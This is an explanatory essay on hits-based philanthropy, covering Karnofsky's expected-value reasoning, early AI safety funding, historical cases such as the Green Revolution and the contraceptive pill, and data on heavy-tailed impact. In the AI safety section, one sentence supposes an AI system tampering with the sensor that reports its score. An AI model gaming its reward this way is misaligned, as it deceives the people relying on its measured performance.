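# Hits-based giving and the funding of long shots in AI safety

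## What is hits-based giving?

Hits-based giving is a grantmaking strategy in which a funder chooses grants for their expected value and accepts that most may fail, because a few very large successes can account for most of the impact. In *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) set out the strategy for the Open Philanthropy Project, which he had co-founded. The organisation was later renamed Open Philanthropy and then, in late 2025, Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety by a wide margin.

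Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The sums come out equal:

- the safe grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
- the risky grant: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

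A funder who ranks grants by expected value alone has no reason to prefer a safer grant expected to prevent 500 deaths over a risky one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, or the reverse. The risky grant would be better if its chance of success were 11%, since it would then prevent 550 deaths in expectation, and worse if the chance were 9%, since the figure would fall to 450. Ranking grants this way doesn't favour risk for its own sake, and Karnofsky described his organisation as unusually agnostic about risk. Whether donors ought to rank grants by expected value alone is contested.

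A hit is a grant that does enough good to make up for many failed grants. In the example, one success does as much good as ten safe grants, so it makes up for nine failures. A funder still needs to make many risky grants or accept a substantial risk of having no hits. Ten independent risky grants should produce one hit on average, but there is about a 35% chance that they produce none. With fifty such grants, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

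Karnofsky wrote that his organisation would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. The figure was the outer limit of the risk it would accept, but readers sometimes take it as a quota. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post that proposed studying the question, described the strategy as one in which 90% of grants have zero impact. Coefficient Giving's newer restatement, *Hits-Based Giving*, instead predicts that some grants will have no impact, many will perform about as well as expected, and a few will account for an outsized share of the good.

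Karnofsky gave three reasons to think that maximising expected value will often lead philanthropists to fund long shots. First, a few past donors seem to have taken large risks and had enormous effects, most famously by funding the research behind the Green Revolution in agriculture. Second, philanthropists are better placed to take risks than investors, who must make a profit, or governments, which must justify their work to a wide public. Third, venture capital, which also divides a fixed sum among projects with very uncertain outcomes, already relies on a few large successes. Coefficient Giving has since added a fourth reason, which is that ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal have usually been funded already.

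### Rules to drop and rules to keep

Much of the 2016 essay lists sensible habits that Karnofsky thought a hits-based funder should give up. He asked whether each habit would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable, and rejected those that would, even if they might be good rules elsewhere.

Hits-based giving does not require strong evidence. Good evidence takes sustained, well-resourced effort, so it tends to exist where other funders have already been, and nobody can run a predictive trial of a policy campaign or a new line of research. Nor does hits-based giving require a high chance of success, since it usually takes strong evidence to justify a high probability. Karnofsky also declined to defer to experts, because a funder who follows conventional wisdom will end up in causes that already have support, and early work that changes expert opinion might itself be a hit.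 However, he would count it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with his organisation's view of a subject. Where experts disagree, he wanted staff to learn enough to take a side.

He was just as wary of having to justify every grant in writing. Staff who know they must defend a grant in public may avoid one whose case rests on years of conversations and scattered knowledge, and such cases are often the neglected ones. At his organisation, staff therefore argued for a grant internally, and other people turned the internal document into a public one only after decision-makers had approved the grant's basic ideas. The discarded habits also include avoiding controversy and, more contentiously, putting very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest.

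Giving up any of these habits removes a check against bad grants. Karnofsky himself asked what would then separate good giving from funding whatever excites the staff. He offered his answers as working principles and admitted that he knew too little about the philanthropists behind past hits to say much with confidence.

One shortcut for judging a project is to look at its best and worst plausible cases. In principle, a grantmaker (the person who finds, investigates and recommends grants) would weight every outcome by its probability and add up the results. In practice, Karnofsky suggested asking how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. The first answer is a proxy for the project's importance, and the second determines how cautiously to proceed. Because this shortcut leaves out probabilities, it is safest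 when projects differ much more in their best cases than in their odds of reaching them. Karnofsky expected best cases to differ a great deal.

Another principle is deep knowledge of a field and its people. Suppose a funder who knows a field only superficially finds a project exciting. If other funders find it exciting too, the money is redundant. If they have passed it over, they may have had good reasons that the newcomer cannot see. Only someone who knows the field very well can tell a project that others have overlooked from one that they have sensibly rejected. For the same reason, he advises studying the other funders in a field and hesitating over anything that suits them. A grant's value lies in its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another donor would have funded a project six months later,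 the grant's impact is only that the project was funded six months sooner.

Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise among many people with different views is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. In 2016 every grant needed approval from Karnofsky and Tuna, but the aim was for the best-informed staff member to set the strategy for a whole cause, as Chloe Cockburn was to do for criminal justice reform and Lewis Bollard for farm animal welfare. The two approvers would question that person hard at first and less as trust grew. For the same reason, Karnofsky preferred to find strong leaders and give them money with few or no conditions, rather than hire unremarkable people to carry out the funder's own plan.

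The essay's ideal grant is one that a trusted specialist badly wants to make, to a person with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. The grant sounds strange to the senior decision-maker at first, but the specialist has already thought about the objections the decision-maker raises.

The restatement is somewhat stricter. Coefficient Giving now says it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like, and that it looks for people with strong track records even where the approach is unproven. Its grantmakers forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts over time. It also concedes that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. This can be a practical reason to choose the safer of two options. In the worked example, if the true chance of success were 5% instead of 10%, the risky grant would be worth half as much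 as the safe one.

### Boldness and arrogance

A funder who follows this advice will look overconfident and underinformed to many outsiders, and Karnofsky accepted some real risk of actually being so. He called this failing "arrogance" and argued that observers can distinguish it from a hits-based approach by how the funder behaves. An arrogant funder is certain of being right and implies that other people's causes are unimportant, whereas a hits-based funder can back an idea heavily while stating its doubts. He also expected a hits-based funder to work seriously on the case against an idea as well as the case for it. Finally, he ruled out deception and coercion, because he thought that people convinced of their own contrarian ideas had done a great deal of harm by deciding that the ends justified the means.

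Outsiders can easily check whether a funder admits uncertainty, but it is much harder for them to tell how well its staff understood the objections to a grant when the funder deliberately does not write down its full reasoning. To address this, Karnofsky said his organisation would aim to publish the main pros and cons of each decision, the key premises and the process it had followed, along with what a reader might do to reach a confident view. He acknowledged that this would often leave readers unsure whether a grant was a good idea, and that people who did not already trust the organisation would not always find enough reason in its write-ups to do so.

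### The contrast with GiveWell

That last admission sets hits-based giving apart from the approach of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky had earlier co-founded with Elie Hassenfeld. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures. GiveWell recommends charities to the general public and publishes its full analysis so that outsiders can follow it. GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2021) lists four criteria: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, transparency, and room for more funding. A hits-based funder also considers cost-effectiveness and whether extra money is needed, but it requires less evidence and much less transparency.

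Both approaches try to do the most good per dollar, so they can be compared. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that highly studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. At that price, $1 million saves about 200 lives. To match that on average, a speculative grant of the same size with a 10% chance of working would have to save 2,000 lives if it worked. The comparison is difficult because the estimate for health programmes is based on years of trials, while the estimate for the speculative grant depends on someone's judgment of both its chance of working and how many lives it would save.

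Coefficient Giving uses both methods. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, a little over 10% of its expected giving that year. Berger at first expected the best grants to be either proven programmes or long shots, because grants in between seemed to combine some risk and poor feedback with too little upside. Partly because of results in housing policy, he now thinks a funder can find excellent grants at any level of risk.

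### Why AI safety looked like a candidate

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. In the 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky distinguished misuse, in which people use a powerful system to cause destruction, from accidents, in which a system pursues a badly specified goal in ways its designers never intended. For example, a system built to maximise a score might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the score.

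Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identified only a handful of organisations working on these risks. The two established ones, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had about $1 million a year, and few of the people involved had much expertise in machine learning.

The stakes, however, looked enormous. Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought the consequences were large enough to more than offset the discount for a 10% chance. The reasoning is similar to the example with the 5,000 deaths, but it involves more steps. The 10% was only the chance that the technology would arrive. Valuing a grant also requires three probabilities that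 Karnofsky did not quantify: the chance that the technology would threaten a catastrophe, that research done decades in advance would still be relevant, and that nobody else would have done it in time.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation was tractability, or whether useful progress was possible. The 2015 review raised a related worry, that early efforts would prove redundant because other people would do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand. Karnofsky replied that fields grow slowly and that philanthropists are well placed to support them as they grow. Even if the first research projects failed, there might be more technically trained people who had thought about the problem. Before committing, he and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though most of these researchers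 had given the subject little thought and a few prominent likely sceptics declined to talk.

At first, the bet on AI took up a larger share of senior staff time than of money. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky counted about $11 million in AI grants in 2016, out of more than $100 million in total grants.

A 2015 grant shows how a funder can reason about counterfactual impact. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, was running the first formal grant competition in AI safety with money from Elon Musk, who had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. It thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded the extra projects otherwise, but that some of them were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere. If a third would have, the grant can be credited with only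 the other two thirds of the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this reduced the grant's impact but made it anyway, partly because it did not want a rejection to discourage able academics on their first contact with the field.

### The early funders

Open Philanthropy became the dominant funder of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave $409 million to the field in 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026, though the 2026 figure also includes other catastrophic risks.

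The Future of Life Institute brought mainstream academics into AI safety with a grant competition. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, according to *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before Open Philanthropy entered the field, and he helped found the Future of Life Institute. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants for that year. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019. Moskovitz joined it as a second funder in 2026.

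The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and specialised in small, early-stage grants, many of them to individuals. Its managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them recalled that few other funders were making AI safety grants when it began. Its successor is the Transformative AI Fund, also part of EA Funds. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure".

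## Do the famous historical successes support it?

Karnofsky's historical argument in 2016 rested on three cases: the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of crop research in Mexico, Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, and foundations' funding of the American conservative legal movement. He offered them as examples of very large effects, good or bad. Each case supports hits-based giving only if the donor's money also made the difference and the project looked unlikely to succeed when the donor funded it.

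### Crop research in Mexico

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding wheat, rice and other crops through developing countries from the mid-1960s. It grew out of a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation set up in 1943 to help poor farmers in Mexico. Gregg Easterbrook told the story in *Forgotten Benefactor of Humanity*, his 1997 Atlantic profile of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Henry Wallace, a former US agriculture secretary from the family behind a large seed company, urged the foundation to act after he failed to get money from Congress for farm aid to Mexico. Borlaug soon took charge of the wheat programme, a job few people wanted.

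The programme was first meant to teach Mexican farmers better methods, but under Borlaug it turned to breeding. Its main product was a short-stalked wheat that put more of its energy into grain and stayed upright when ripe. In the 1960s the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations and several aid agencies built on this work by funding permanent research centres, one for rice in the Philippines and another for wheat and maize in Mexico. The centres worked on a new scale. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) notes that India's whole national rice programme made at most a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while breeders at the new rice centre averaged more than 2,500.

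The original grant was only partly a long shot. Congress had refused to pay, and nobody in 1943 had much reason to expect that wheat from Mexico would one day feed India. But high-yield farming was already showing results in the American Midwest, where Borlaug had noticed that the farms trying it seemed to suffer least in the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. The foundation could reasonably expect some success from taking the method to Mexico.

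That spread depended on events no funder could have planned. State grain monopolies in India and Pakistan resisted the new seeds until famine in 1965 changed their governments' minds. Then the two countries went to war, and the emergency allowed Borlaug to bypass the monopolies. He later said that without the war he might never have been free to test his ideas. Pakistan was growing enough wheat for itself by 1968, and India was growing enough cereals by 1974.

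The foundation's aims also changed. The policy scholar Roger Pielke writes that population growth was not the main motive for the early work, and that the foundation tied its farm programmes to fears of overpopulation and political unrest only in the late 1940s. This complicates Karnofsky's advice to judge a project by its best plausible case. A grantmaker following it in 1943 would have had to imagine a success on another continent, more than 20 years away, serving a goal the foundation did not yet have.

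### Where "a billion lives" comes from

Karnofsky cited a Wikipedia article that credited the Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. Easterbrook had written in 1997 that Borlaug's kind of farming "may have prevented a billion deaths". Later writers dropped the "may". An article from the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, describes the magazine that published Easterbrook as "estimating" that Borlaug and the people he trained saved a billion lives. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Green Revolution saved 1-2 billion lives globally* (2025) gives a higher range.

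The historian Nick Cullather found no data behind such estimates of lives saved. In History News Network's *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy*, he traced them to forecasts from the 1960s, when books such as Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve. When the famines did not happen, writers counted the predicted deaths as lives the new seeds had saved. That count is valid only if the forecasts were sound, and Cullather gives reasons to doubt them. CIA analysts thought farmers had planted too little of the new wheat to explain the record harvests of 1968. China had recovered without it, and the analysts attributed the good harvests to the weather. American food aid had also been holding down grain prices in Asia, and farmers returned to wheat when the shipments fell in 1967.

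According to MPR News' *On Norman Borlaug* (2009), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone goes further and denies that Borlaug saved any lives. Part of Stone's evidence, which the campaign group GMWatch reprinted in *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019), is that growth in India's food-grain production slowed from 2.8% to 1.9% a year during the Green Revolution. The slowdown doesn't prove his claim, because production might have grown even more slowly without the new seeds.

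Gollin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different crops in the same country and year. They established when breeders first released a high-yielding variety of each crop, then compared the yields of crops that had such a variety with those of crops that did not yet have one. A drought or reform that affects all of a country's crops equally does not distort this comparison. Across 90 developing countries, cereal yields grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster once a new variety was available.

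The second step used the fact that some countries stood to gain more than others. A country that already grew wheat and rice received better seeds early, while one that grew cassava had to wait until the 1980s. The three economists used each country's original mix of crops to predict how much the new varieties would raise its yields, then checked whether the countries with larger predicted gains became richer. They did, and their incomes began to pull ahead about ten years after the first seeds arrived.

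By this method, the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44% by 2010. Without the Green Revolution, income per person in the developing world would have been about half of what it was. The economists think this comparison overstates the benefit, because commercial breeders or national institutes might eventually have made the same breakthroughs. They prefer to estimate the cost of a ten-year delay, which they put at 17% of income per person in 2010 and about $83 trillion in lost output over the whole period, or roughly one year of world GDP.

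These results make the Green Revolution one of the most important economic events of the 20th century, but they do not fit the claim that it saved a billion lives. The new varieties reduced births by more than they reduced deaths, so a ten-year delay would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010.

*Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, by von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, provides better evidence on deaths. It uses data on more than 600,000 children in 37 developing countries and estimates that modern crop varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 18%. UC San Diego's summary gives the total in its title, *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*. That total is about a tenth of the popular figure and leaves out older children and adults, but it comes from records of births and deaths.

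The Green Revolution also caused harm, and Gollin and colleagues left environmental damage out of their totals. Grist (2009) reported that the new wheat in Punjab needed steady irrigation and heavy doses of imported fertiliser and pesticide. According to an article in Toward Freedom, the Green Revolution led to falling water tables, chemical contamination, lost topsoil, more poverty and a wider gap between rich and poor. Cullather writes that after Pakistan's bumper harvest, absentee landlords raised rents, and tenant farmers rose up and overthrew the government.

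The charge that the Green Revolution increased poverty is the weakest of these. Average incomes rose even in the least developed countries, and infant mortality fell especially sharply among poor households. The environmental charges are harder to dismiss. Gollin and colleagues found that higher yields led farmers to use less land for food crops than they otherwise would have. This helps preserve forests but does not replenish depleted aquifers.

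It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the Rockefeller Foundation. Other foundations and governments paid for much of the work after 1943, and the US government had Cold War reasons to support farm research in Asia and Latin America, so it might have funded the work later if the foundation hadn't. Gollin and colleagues had no exact figure for what the research centres spent, but they were confident that the gains exceeded it by several orders of magnitude. If the foundation deserves credit for only 1% of the $83 trillion, its share would still be $830 billion.

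### The contraceptive pill

McCormick's bet was much smaller. In the 1950s the campaigner Margaret Sanger had the idea for a birth control pill, and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had a research team. Wiblin and Harris (2018) write in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, their introduction to a podcast interview with Karnofsky, that Sanger and Pincus could not proceed until McCormick gave them a cheque for $40,000. This paid only for the start of the pill's development. Jonathan Eig, in Karnofsky's source, the history *The Birth of the Pill*, credits McCormick as the only funder of crucial early research. US regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960.

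McCormick had trained as a biologist and had Sanger as an adviser, so she was better placed than most donors to judge the project. Governments and other funders stayed away largely because contraception was so controversial, rather than because they expected the science to fail. Karnofsky did not estimate how likely the project looked to succeed at the time. The case is therefore good evidence that controversy can leave a valuable project without money, but weaker evidence for backing projects that will probably fail.

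Wiblin and Harris claim only that the pill would not have arrived when it did without McCormick. Once attitudes to contraception had changed, a drug company or a government would have had good reason to pay for the same research, so the impact of her money is how many years sooner the pill arrived. Neither they nor Karnofsky estimated that number. Even a year or two would be a very large return on $40,000, given how many women came to use the pill.

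### The conservative legal movement

The third case comes from Steven Teles's 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, about the effort to move American courts and law schools to the right. Luke Muehlhauser summarised the book in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* and found that the few other sources he consulted broadly agreed with it.

The movement's first success was law and economics, which uses economic analysis to study legal rules. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, its most energetic organiser, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and federal judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. The John M. Olin Foundation learned about the field from Manne and began funding programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative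 foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million, or more than $9 million in 2017 money. Teles called law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous 30 years.

Olin's money does not look like a bet on a long shot. By the time the foundation arrived, the field was about 40 years old and its scholars were finding important results with ease. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that went from idea to acceptance by a major law review in only four days. Law and economics would probably have kept growing without Olin, but the foundation may have sped it up a good deal, because programmes at Chicago, Yale and Harvard put pressure on other law schools to start their own.

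Conservative litigation went much worse at first. In the 1970s donors put millions of dollars into public-interest law firms. Each firm covered one region and relied on local businessmen, who tended to abandon conservative principles when government intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly all of this work. Many foundations then moved their money to new groups, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and a second generation of law firms that won some of the important cases they brought to the Supreme Court.

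Even the early failures are hard to judge. *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* (Decker 2018) follows one of the first firms, the Pacific Legal Foundation. Its founders set it up in 1973 to defend California's government against lawsuits from liberal groups. Within a year it had opened a practice that sued government agencies on behalf of property owners. In 1987 that campaign ended in a Supreme Court ruling against one of the state's main tools for controlling building on the coast. The Reagan administration also gave important posts to lawyers from the foundation and similar firms. A donor who judged the grant by its original purpose would have missed both results.

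Of Karnofsky's three examples, this is the only one in which the donors clearly made many bets and expected to lose most of them. According to Philanthropy Daily, the heads of the Scaife, Bradley and Olin foundations gave small grants to many people, knowing that most would fail. Teles thought this worked because the funders also learned from their failures. Like Karnofsky, the funders relied on their own judgment of the people they funded and did not insist on measurable results.

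It is harder to say what would have happened without the conservative foundations. Corporations also paid for much of the movement, and conservatives were gaining power in Washington anyway. The foundations' reputation for effectiveness is weak evidence, since their opponents also have reasons to exaggerate it. Schambra (2006), in *How Effective Is Conservative Philanthropy?*, observed that leading critics of American conservatism readily describe its foundations as enormously effective.

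Karnofsky measured only the size of the effects, which matters in this case because someone who thinks the movement damaged American law would count it as a very large loss. A record of big effects supports hits-based giving only if most of the effects were good, or if funders can tell beforehand which ones will be.

### The uncounted failures

Karnofsky picked these cases because they had succeeded, and in the 2018 interview he called the case studies he had learned from "cherry-picked". Famous successes are evidence of how much good a long shot can do, but they are almost useless for estimating how likely one is to work. Historians could have the same few spectacular stories to tell if one long shot in 100 succeeded, or if donors tried many more and only one in 100,000 did.

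If the Rockefeller Foundation's share of the Green Revolution was worth $830 billion, it would cover the cost of 83,000 failed projects at $10 million each. This is the best reason to take the historical argument seriously. But nobody has measured the foundation's share of the credit, and a donor could defend almost any project the same way by imagining a big enough payoff. Breaking even is also not enough, since the money could have gone to programmes with proven benefits.

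Karnofsky (2012) had noticed the problem years before he wrote the essay. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, he reviewed the casebook to Joel Fleishman's *The Foundation*, which describes 100 of the most successful foundation projects since 1900. He complained that it included no failures for comparison, often made little or no case that a project had achieved much, and gave foundations credit too readily. For instance, it implied that the Rockefeller Foundation's work on population was responsible for slower population growth, which he thought had other, more likely causes.

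Karnofsky found 14 of the casebook's 100 cases especially impressive. They included nine of the 22 cases from before 1950 (about 40%) but only five of the 78 later ones (about 6%). One explanation he offered is that governments have since taken over much of what foundations used to do. US government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009. If that explanation is right, the odds donors faced in 1943 would be a poor guide to the odds today, even if someone could work them out.

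Open Philanthropy later commissioned historians to study individual cases. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists the studies, which include ones on the Affordable Care Act, same-sex marriage and the price of HIV drugs, but none on the Green Revolution or the pill. The studies can correct a flattering story about a particular grant, but most of their subjects are again well-known achievements.

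Muehlhauser's review is an exception, since it includes two fields that barely grew, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines). Philanthropists did much to sustain both for decades. In the fields that did grow, he found that donors mostly did the obvious things, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and research centres, and that these often worked. The John A. Hartford Foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million to build up medical care for older people in the United States. Many of the projects went well and some disappointed, which Muehlhauser considered typical of the cases he had studied. This pattern looks more like a steady return than like one hit making up for nine failures.

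For *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky asked several scholars, including Teles, how often donors who try to change policy succeed. He concluded that nobody had systematically studied a large number of attempts. He thought his organisation might one day catalogue the policy work of a representative set of foundations, including the failures.

Peter Wildeford proposed a similar count in December 2016, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. The count would add up the good done by the greatest hits of the ten biggest foundations between 1975 and 2000, then divide it by everything those foundations had spent, including on failures. Wildeford would have found hits-based giving convincing even if the result was no better than giving cash to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly, since many foundations are not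 trying to do the most good they can. Wildeford also worried that a funder with poor judgment would in effect be giving at random, and would do only as much good as the average project in its field.

In March 2017 Wildeford and a colleague redesigned the study so that a volunteer could compare five large foreign-aid funders that took risks with five that preferred proven programmes. The volunteer would choose four of each funder's ten largest grants, two that seemed likely to have had the most impact and two that seemed average, and estimate what all 40 had achieved. The new design would have been easier to carry out, but it lost much of the first plan's value. Choosing grants for their apparent impact again favours successes, and a study of each funder's largest grants would miss a cheque like McCormick's.

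The project stopped in August 2017 for lack of data. Most of the big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did had usually started them after 2000. Wildeford's post reports no completed count, and Coefficient Giving's list of historical studies doesn't include one.

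## Do a few projects really account for most of the good done?

Researchers have measured how results vary across health programmes, scientific papers, inventions and a few portfolios of grants, though nobody has finished the count of foundation grants that Wildeford proposed. Most of the measured distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of the cases accounts for a large share of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest 1% of adults account for barely more than 1% of all adults' combined height.

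### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes. It has a minimum value m and a tail index a, and the fraction of projects worth more than x is (m/x)^a. A lower index means a heavier tail. If a is 3, one in eight of the projects worth more than a given amount is also worth more than twice that amount, compared with nearly half if a is 1.1.

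The share of the total held by the best projects follows in a few steps. To be in the top fraction p, a project must be worth at least m × p^(−1/a). The projects above any bar are worth, on average, a/(a − 1) times the bar, and all projects together average a/(a − 1) times m. The top fraction is therefore p^(−1/a) times as good as the average project. Multiplying by p gives its share of the total:

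share = p^(1 − 1/a)

For the top 1% of projects, p is 0.01:

- if a = 3, the share is 0.01^0.667, or about 5%
- if a = 1.5, the share is 0.01^0.333, or about 22%
- if a = 1.1, the share is 0.01^0.091, or about 66%

The formula works only if the index a is greater than 1, because otherwise the average is infinite. The result is very sensitive to small changes in a. A few projects do most of the good when a is 1.1, but less than a quarter of it when a is 1.5.

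A general reason to expect heavy tails in philanthropy is that a programme's value per dollar is a product of several factors, such as how many people it reaches, how likely it is to work and how much it helps each person. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This distribution looks much like a Pareto distribution over most of its range but has fewer extreme values.

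### Health and social programmes

Health has some of the best data. The World Bank's Disease Control Priorities reports estimate how much good different health programmes do per dollar in developing countries. They count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) used the second edition's figures to compare 108 programmes, which ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. If a donor spent the same amount on each, the best 20% would produce 80% of the benefit, as in a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter a of about 1.16.

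In *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving, Benjamin Todd looked for the same pattern elsewhere. The table compares the best 2.5% of programmes in several of his datasets with the median and the mean. The last column shows the share of all benefits that the best 2.5% would produce if every programme received the same funding, calculated by multiplying the ratio to the mean by 2.5%.

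| Programmes | Best 2.5% compared with median | Best 2.5% compared with mean | Share of benefits from best 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (2006 data) | 52 times | 11 times | 27% |
| Health in developing countries (third edition) | 38 times | 10 times | 25% |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times | 38% |
| US social policies with positive effects | 68 times | 16 times | 40% |
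| Education in poorer countries | 220 times | 20 times | 50% |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times | 20% |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times | 6% |

The mean is the fairer comparison for a donor, because a donor who chose at random would get the mean on average. The best programmes are usually 8 to 20 times better than the mean, far less than the ratios of thousands that people sometimes quote from Ord's comparison of the best programme with the worst. Some of these figures also depend on very few cases. The education data for poorer countries cover 41 programmes, so the best 2.5% is a single programme.

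UK education is the exception. Todd suggests that its programmes may be more alike, and that most of its figures are less erratic than single estimates because they combine many studies. If the second explanation is right, part of the spread in the other rows may be error in the estimates.

Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted a Pareto distribution to 93 health programmes from the third edition and found a tail index of 1.11. At that index, the top 1% of programmes would account for 63% of the total and the top 2.5% for 69%, but in Todd's table the best 2.5% account for only a quarter. Both figures for the top 2.5% can be right, because the Pareto figure includes programmes so good that a sample of 93 would usually contain none of them. Dickens also found that a lognormal distribution fitted the data well, and those extreme programmes would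 be much rarer under a lognormal.

### Inventions and portfolios of grants

Returns on inventions are heavy-tailed too. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight datasets on inventions from companies and universities. The top 10% accounted for between 48% and 93% of the returns, which would correspond to tail indexes of about 1.5 and 1.03. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports that the most valuable 10% of patents accounted for 69% of total patent value in France, 56% in the UK and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half accounted for between 2% and 7%. Venture capital returns are also very concentrated. These figures measure money that owners or investors made, which may be a poor guide to how much good an invention did.

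Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments should not judge a technology programme by its number of failures, and warned that even a large portfolio remains risky. If results follow a bell curve, a funder can halve the uncertainty in its average result by making four times as many grants. If they follow a Pareto distribution, it needs about eight times as many when the exponent a is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when a is 1.1. A funder making several hundred grants with heavy-tailed results could still do far better or worse than the grants' expected value.

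The closest equivalent to Wildeford's count comes from Development Innovation Ventures, a fund that the US aid agency USAID set up to test new ideas for fighting poverty. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* describes the fund's first 41 projects, which won grants between 2010 and 2012. Nine of them reached more than a million people. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded the fund, and three colleagues estimated the dollar value of five of the nine, including water treatment dispensers, cheap glasses and road safety stickers. Duflo and Kremer (2023) put the benefits of those five at $281 million by 2019, or 17 times the cost of the whole portfolio.

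The Global Innovation Fund used the same method on its own early portfolio of 38 investments. The fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* reports that five of them produced $1.68 billion in net benefits, of which the fund claimed credit for $582 million.

These are good examples of a few successes justifying the cost of many other projects, although in both cases people connected with the fund did the evaluation. They are weaker evidence that a few projects did most of the good, because the method compares the benefits of a few successes with the total cost and leaves out what the other projects achieved.

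### Spread that a funder can predict

Todd uses a lottery to show a further problem, which is that equally good bets can have very unequal results. If 1,000 people buy tickets and one wins, that person gets all the winnings, but every ticket was worth the same before the draw. The risky grants described earlier, each with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, work the same way. One of ten such grants might do all the good, but a funder would have had no reason beforehand to prefer it to the other nine.

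When a few projects do most of the good, funders have a reason to tolerate failure. Searching hard for the best projects helps only to the extent that funders can predict which ones will do better.

Research on scientific careers gives a rough idea of how well hits can be predicted. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) followed 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted each paper's citations ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other they published, and nothing in the earlier papers predicted it.

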